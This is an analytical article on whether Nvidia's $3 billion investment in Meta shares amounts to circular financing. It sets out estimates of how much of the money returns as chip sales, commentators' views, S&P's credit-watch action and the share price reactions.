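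A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. Cloud companies buy chips partly because AI developers have promised to rent them, and those developers often rely on investors' money. In 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft and reportedly about $300 billion from Oracle. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Microsoft and Oracle would need fewer chips, although Nvidia lists neither in its accounts as a company it supports. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) similarly warns that circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

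Nvidia answered its critics in a memo to financial analysts in November 2025. It said that, unlike Lucent, it didn't rely on vendor financing to increase its revenue, and that the companies it invested in earned most of their revenue from customers other than Nvidia. It also said its customers paid their bills in 53 days on average. A company pushing unwanted chips onto weak buyers would usually wait longer to be paid.

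The payment times are good evidence against the kind of trouble Lucent had, where customers took equipment and owed the money for years. But they don't rule out circular financing through shares. In the $10 billion example, the customer could pay its bill the same day with the cash the supplier had just given it.

Nvidia's strongest argument in 2025 was that its investments were small. It said it had invested $4.7 billion in the first nine months of its financial year, about 3% of its revenue. The comparable figure a year later appears to be $58.1 billion, roughly 12 times as much, which makes the argument much weaker. The two figures may not cover exactly the same kinds of shares, but that is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

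There is still a good case for these investments. Nvidia earns more cash than it can easily spend on its own business, and it knows a lot about which AI companies are growing. Its shares in the successful ones could be worth far more than it paid. Nvidia may also benefit from keeping many AI companies alive, because if only a few huge buyers remained, they would have more power to demand lower prices.

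### Why are regulators worried?

The Fed and the ECB are more concerned about who else would lose money than about Nvidia's shareholders. Lichtenberg explains that large technology companies use leases and guarantees to support projects with weaker credit. Developers then borrow against those promises. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data centers and related borrowers.

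Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said on 16 November that this lack of transparency could make a sell-off worse, because investors would find it "hard to know where risk resides". Van Nieuwerburgh also warns that the new financing structures hide obligations that arise only if something goes wrong. A fund might own debt from ten data center projects and believe it has spread its risk, even though several depend on the same tenant or on a guarantee from the same chip maker.

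In September and October, the Fed asked 23 contacts at banks, investment funds and similar firms about risks to the financial system, and 87% named AI, up from 50% in May. The answers covered several kinds of AI risk, including high share prices and cyberattacks, so they don't show how many contacts were worried about circular financing.

### Has Nvidia's credit rating suffered?

Nvidia's credit rating is under review, but S&P Global Ratings has not given customer financing as the reason. On 25 November 2026, the agency placed Nvidia's AA rating on "CreditWatch negative", which means a downgrade is likely. *S&P Puts Nvidia's Credit Rating on Downgrade Watch Over Governance* (Faisal, 2026) reports that S&P could lower the rating by late February 2027. The cut would probably be one step, to AA−, which is still a strong rating.

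S&P put Nvidia on notice for a possible downgrade because of the turmoil around chief executive Jensen Huang, who resigned on 12 November and has since returned. The agency said his return "does not sufficiently answer our questions" about how the board oversees executives' conduct. It also worries about how much Nvidia depends on one person. *Credit rating agency puts Nvidia on notice for possible downgrade* (Morales, 2026) reports that S&P thinks some board members may no longer be independent enough, and Faisal reports that the agency pointed to how long they have served.

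A German market report, *Nvidia droht Rating-Herabstufung durch S&P Global Ratings* (2026), likewise stresses that S&P found no fault with the business itself. It adds that Moody's, another large rating agency, had already threatened a downgrade. Nvidia's shares still fell by more than 7% on the news, a loss of over $250 billion in market value, according to the Austrian magazine Trend (2026).

S&P had confirmed the AA rating only three months earlier, as the Russian news agency Prime (2026) reported on 18 August. By then, Nvidia had already announced its investments in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave, and the press had reported the possible $250 billion guarantee. S&P evidently didn't think what it knew of these deals justified a lower rating. That is fairly reassuring for Nvidia's lenders, but a credit rating measures only how likely a company is to repay its debts. Nvidia could lose a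 large part of its sales and badly disappoint its shareholders and still pay every lender on time.

The governance problems could still affect Nvidia's customers. Lenders accept Nvidia's guarantees because they trust it to pay years from now, so a guarantee is worth less if they start to doubt Nvidia. A one-step cut in its credit rating, to AA−, would hardly weaken that trust. But Trend reports that S&P expects to stop there only if no investigation or new revelation damages Nvidia's reputation or business.

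## Is the Meta stake circular financing?

Nvidia's stake in Meta fits only a loose definition of circular financing. Nvidia agreed to put money into a customer, and some of that money may come back as chip sales. But Meta would almost certainly have bought the same chips without Nvidia's money. The $3 billion equals about eight days of Meta's capital spending, and other investors wanted far more shares than Meta was selling.

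The charge that Nvidia is paying Meta to buy its chips rests on three claims:

1. Nvidia gives money to a customer.
2. The money helps pay for Nvidia's products.
3. Without the money, the customer would buy less, or buy later.

The last claim matters most. If it is false, Nvidia has simply bought shares in a company that is also its customer.

### Did Nvidia give Meta money?

"Gives" is a little misleading because Nvidia was buying shares. The important question is whether it paid more than the shares were worth, because any excess would work like a discount on chips. For example, if Nvidia had paid $700 a share when the market price was $630, Meta would have received $300 million of the $3 billion in excess of the shares' market value.

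Nvidia seems to have paid slightly less than the market price. Yang Chen, writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reported that $625 a share was 2.7% below Meta's closing price on Friday 23 October, the last before the sale. By Monday's close, the shares had fallen to about $630, which made Nvidia's 4.8 million shares worth roughly $25 million more than it paid. Every other buyer got the same discount, so the share price shows no sign of a hidden subsidy.

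### Will the money pay for Nvidia's chips?

Nobody can trace Nvidia's $3 billion through Meta's accounts, because Meta can pay for chips, salaries and buildings from the same pool of money. Meta had $82.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, and its operations bring in about $11 billion a month.

The amount that returns to Nvidia therefore depends on how one counts:

| Assumption | Amount that returns to Nvidia |
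|---|---|
| Meta would have bought the same chips anyway | $0 |
| Meta spends the $3 billion like the rest of its capital budget | About $0.9 billion |
| Meta spends all of it on Nvidia's products | $3 billion |

The middle row assumes that 29% of Meta's capital spending goes to Nvidia, an estimate explained below. Even if the full $3 billion came back to Nvidia as sales, it would be less than 0.7% of Nvidia's yearly revenue at the latest quarter's rate, so this deal can't make Nvidia's sales look much better than they are.

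Some of the money will probably reach Nvidia. Meta said the offering would pay for AI infrastructure, although its launch release lists only "general corporate purposes" for the money from the depositary shares. The Chinese news site Caixin (2026) calls the deal circular, which it defines as the customer spending part of the supplier's money on the supplier's chips. The deal probably fits that definition, but the definition would also cover a deal that had no effect on Meta's orders.

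The forward sale weakens the link, since Meta may not collect the money for Class A shares until November 2027. The delay doesn't eliminate the link completely, because Meta can spend its existing cash sooner if it knows that more is coming.

### How large is $3 billion for Meta?

Nvidia's investment is about 2% of the capital spending Meta plans for 2026. At $140 billion, the middle of Meta's forecast, that is eight days' worth:

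3 ÷ 140 × 365 = 7.8 days

Meta's spending on Nvidia's products is a more useful comparison for the investment than Meta's total budget, since much of that budget goes to buildings, power equipment and other companies' chips. Neither company appears to publish Meta's spending on Nvidia's products, but public numbers allow a rough estimate.

In February, Bloomberg put Meta at about 9% of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's revenue was over $96 billion in the quarter it reported in August, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *3 milliárd dollárt fektet az NVIDIA a Metába* (2026), and $115.8 billion in the next quarter. Nine percent of the two quarters' combined revenue is about $19 billion. Meta's capital spending over roughly the same six months was $66 billion, which suggests that about 29% of it went to Nvidia.

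This estimate could easily be wrong, because Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue may have changed since February and the two companies' quarters end about a month apart. The table therefore also includes assumed figures of 20% and 40%.

| Part of Meta's capital spending that goes to Nvidia | Meta's purchases from Nvidia in 2026 | $3 billion as a percentage of those purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (assumed) | $28 billion | 11% |
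| 29% (estimated) | $41 billion | 7% |
| 40% (assumed) | $56 billion | 5% |

On the middle estimate, Nvidia's investment would pay for just under four weeks of Meta's purchases from Nvidia. Nvidia would have to invest about $20 billion every year to pay for half of those purchases.

### Would Meta have bought fewer chips without it?

Meta agreed to deploy "millions" of Nvidia's processors eight months before Nvidia announced the investment. Meta also had other ways to raise $3 billion. Orders for its April bond sale exceeded the amount sold by about $71 billion, based on figures in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Gets $96 Billion of Orders for Latest Jumbo Bond Sale* (2026), though Meta might have had to pay more interest to borrow again.

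The share sale is even better evidence. Investors ordered about five times the common stock on offer, so Meta could have sold every share without Nvidia, even if they really wanted only half of what they ordered.

Meta increased the common stock offering by $2.5 billion during the day, a little less than Nvidia's investment. The chip makers' interest may have given it the confidence to do so, but with so many orders, it could probably have sold the extra shares to others.

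If Meta would instead have raised and spent $3 billion less without Nvidia's investment, and had cut all its capital spending in proportion, it would have bought about $0.9 billion less from Nvidia. Nvidia might have sold those chips to someone else. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia's web of AI bets* cites Paulo Carvão, a senior fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, as saying that supply still limits the market for AI chips.

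The investment could matter more if chips became plentiful. Carvão expects demand to grow for another 12 to 18 months before it begins to level off, between late October 2027 and April 2028. Meta's deadline for settling the forward sale, 19 November 2027, falls in that period, so Meta could receive the money just as Nvidia starts to need Meta's orders more. Michael Cusumano, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, expects high demand for Nvidia's chips to last three to five years.

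### Could Nvidia's interest have reassured other investors?

If a supplier's purchase of a customer's stock persuades others to buy, it can help the customer by more than the amount invested. Meta's sale was public by 8:34 a.m. Eastern time on 26 October, when Hoffman (2026) published *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*. Meta's filing listed the chip makers' interest in buying up to $5 billion, or 22% of the common stock it then planned to sell, so investors could see that Meta might already have buyers for a large part of that stock.

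Chip makers also know things that most investors don't, such as how many chips Meta has ordered for the coming years. Their interest could suggest that Meta's plans are on track.

However, this signal is weaker than it looks, because a chip maker can benefit from Meta's spending even if Meta's shares do badly. If Nvidia's stake lost 10% of its value, Nvidia would be down $300 million. It could earn that back from about $430 million of extra chip sales, at the 70% margin assumed earlier. That is only about 1% of what Meta seems to buy from it in a year. Unlike a pension fund, Nvidia could therefore have good reason to buy Meta's shares even if it thought they were slightly overpriced.

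Any effect on the price was probably too small to change Meta's plans. If the chip makers' interest raised the price of the Class A shares by 1%, Meta would get an extra $250 million, which is less than a day of its capital spending.

Nvidia was probably one of the largest buyers. Yang, citing Bloomberg, reported that the 15 largest allocations made up about 70% of the common stock. That is about 28 million shares, or an average of 1.9 million per allocation. Nvidia would have received 4.8 million, or 12% of the offering. But more than half of the stock went to long-term investors and existing shareholders, and orders for the preferred stock were also several times the amount offered.

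Nvidia may also have received all the shares it asked for, while investors on average got about a fifth of what they ordered. If Broadcom did buy the last $1 billion of the chip makers' $5 billion, Meta's banks probably filled all three chip makers' orders in full. The banks would then have turned away other investors to make room for them, which would be odd if Meta needed the chip makers' help.

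Nvidia's stake alone also understates the support from suppliers as a group, because Meta can spend AMD's money on Nvidia's chips, or the reverse. If all three companies invested a total of $5 billion, that would cover only 13 days of Meta's capital spending. But Meta may sell up to $60 billion of Class C shares from 2027. If Nvidia and AMD bought the same proportion of those shares as they did in October, they would invest another $6.4 billion.

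### How does Meta differ from a startup?

A stake in Meta is easier to value than a stake in a private AI company, and Meta depends much less on the money. The table compares Meta with a typical loss-making startup.

| | Meta | Loss-making AI startup |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | The market sets it every trading day | Investors negotiate it in occasional funding rounds |
| Main source of money for chips | Its advertising business | Often investors and lenders |
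| Selling the shares | Usually easy | Often hard until the company goes public |
| If demand for AI disappoints | It still has its older apps | It may fail |

Nvidia couldn't easily hide a subsidy by overpaying for Meta's shares, because anyone can compare the $625 it paid per share with the price on the stock exchange. Outsiders have a harder time telling whether a supplier overpaid for shares in a startup, which have no public price.

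Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, makes a similar distinction between customers. He told Hürriyet Daily News that sales to CoreWeave funded by Nvidia's own money are "not as good as" sales to Microsoft, which buys chips to serve OpenAI, a company with business customers willing to pay. Meta resembles Microsoft in that it can pay for most of its chips from its own business. But most of Meta's paying customers are still advertisers, and Meta has yet to show that Muse can cover its own costs. Nvidia's money is also involved in Luria's Microsoft example, since Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI.

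The risks for Nvidia also differ. If a startup runs into trouble, Nvidia can lose both its investment and the startup's orders. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out computing power, fell at least 30% in October because of worries about credit for AI projects, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Meta's shares fell about 14% over a month, according to *NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom May Invest in Meta, Their Own Biggest Customer* (Jadeja, 2026).

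Meta's shares might even rise if Meta bought fewer chips. Caixin reported on 23 October that the shares had dropped by nearly 7%, and in its headline attributed the fall to growth in capital spending. If investors welcomed a cut, Nvidia's stake would gain value as its sales to Meta fell, but the gain would offset little of the lost profit. If Meta cut its purchases from Nvidia by 10%, Nvidia would lose about $2.8 billion of gross profit a year, while a 10% rise in Meta's shares would add only $300 million to the value of Nvidia's stake.

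### What did commentators say?

The earliest comments came before Nvidia had confirmed its investment. On the afternoon of 26 October, MarketWatch quoted Ryan Lee of the fund company Direxion, who said the chip makers' interest was "not surprising" because they need large customers like Meta to keep spending. Bob Lang of Explosive Options made the same point.

Lee and Lang are probably right that Nvidia wanted to support Meta's spending. But its investment probably had little effect on that spending, because Meta had plenty of other money.

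Devon Coombs, who teaches finance at Santa Clara University, was more concerned about how investors should read the chip makers' results. Coombs said investors need to know how much revenue reflects "independent customer demand" and how much depends on investments by companies in the same industry. If all of Nvidia's investment in Meta went back to Nvidia within a year, it would pay for about 7% of Meta's purchases. A rough estimate like this is much harder to make for a private company that publishes no accounts. Coombs also thought the share sale looked like a reasonable way for Meta to pay for its AI investments.

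Caixin described the deal as the first time Nvidia had extended circular financing to another member of the "Magnificent Seven", a group of large American technology companies that also includes Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Tesla. This could be the most important thing about the investment, because people who defend Nvidia's sales often argue that its biggest customers pay for their own chips. That is still almost entirely true of Meta, but the argument would become weaker if more of these companies sold shares to Nvidia.

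Jadeja, who writes for an investment site and rates Meta's shares a "buy", took a friendlier view. He wrote that the chip makers were putting "their own capital behind Meta's demand for computing power". That capital would be at risk, but it amounts to less than two weeks of Meta's spending.

Most of the later defenses are about Nvidia's investments in general. Cusumano told Hürriyet Daily News that Nvidia was "essentially becoming a bank", and he considered it smart for the company to put its profits into AI infrastructure. If Nvidia ran its own data centers instead, it would compete with its biggest customers and might face antitrust complaints. Luria said Nvidia looks for parts of the AI industry that are investing too little and fills the gaps. "It's unprecedented, but it appears to be working," he said. Huang has argued that the leading AI labs are the first startups that need tens of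 billions of dollars to get going.

Luria's and Huang's arguments don't fit Meta well, because Meta is not a startup and, at $140 billion a year, is very unlikely to be investing too little. Cusumano's argument is more relevant, because Nvidia has to put its profits somewhere and Meta's shares are at least easy to sell.

Carvão saw "nothing intrinsically wrong" with Nvidia helping its clients, but warned that close ties make it harder to judge how much demand will last. Meta's case is clearer than most because its accounts and share price are public.

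### What reasons did the companies give?

In its October announcement, Nvidia doesn't explain why it wanted Meta's shares. The company covers the investment in one sentence, and neither Huang nor Zuckerberg mentions it in the statements that follow.

AMD presented its own purchase in a similar way. Dina quotes AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, as saying that with the company's Helios racks running at Meta, "we are taking that partnership to a new scale".

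Both chip makers announced their share purchases together with news about equipment for Meta. They could have bought the shares on the stock exchange with much less publicity, so they probably wanted to show support for a customer. The suspicion of circular financing is therefore understandable, but this doesn't show that Meta agreed to buy anything in return.

### How did the share prices react?

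Meta's shares fell on the day of the sale and again the next day:

| Date (2026) | Meta's closing price | Change | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 23 October | About $642 | – | Last close before the sale |
| Monday 26 October | About $630 | −1.9% | Meta launches the sale before trading begins |
| Tuesday 27 October | $620 | −1.6% | First trading day after Nvidia's announcement |

Monday's fall can't be a reaction to Nvidia's announcement, which came out about ten hours after the market closed. Investors knew that day that three chip makers might take part, but they also learned that Meta wanted to sell up to $95 billion of stock, which probably mattered much more to the price.

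Tuesday's fall is hard to interpret too. By then, investors also knew that Meta had enlarged the sale and set the price at $625. About half of the fall brought the shares down to that level, and share prices commonly move toward the offering price after a large sale. AMD also announced its investment that day. If Nvidia's support reassured investors, the effect wasn't strong enough to keep the price above what Nvidia had just paid.

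Nvidia's own share price is even less informative about the deal. The $3 billion is less than 0.1% of the company's market value, so even if investors had considered it all wasted, that alone would have justified a fall too small to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. The much larger fall in late November followed S&P's warning about Nvidia's credit rating, which had nothing to do with Meta.
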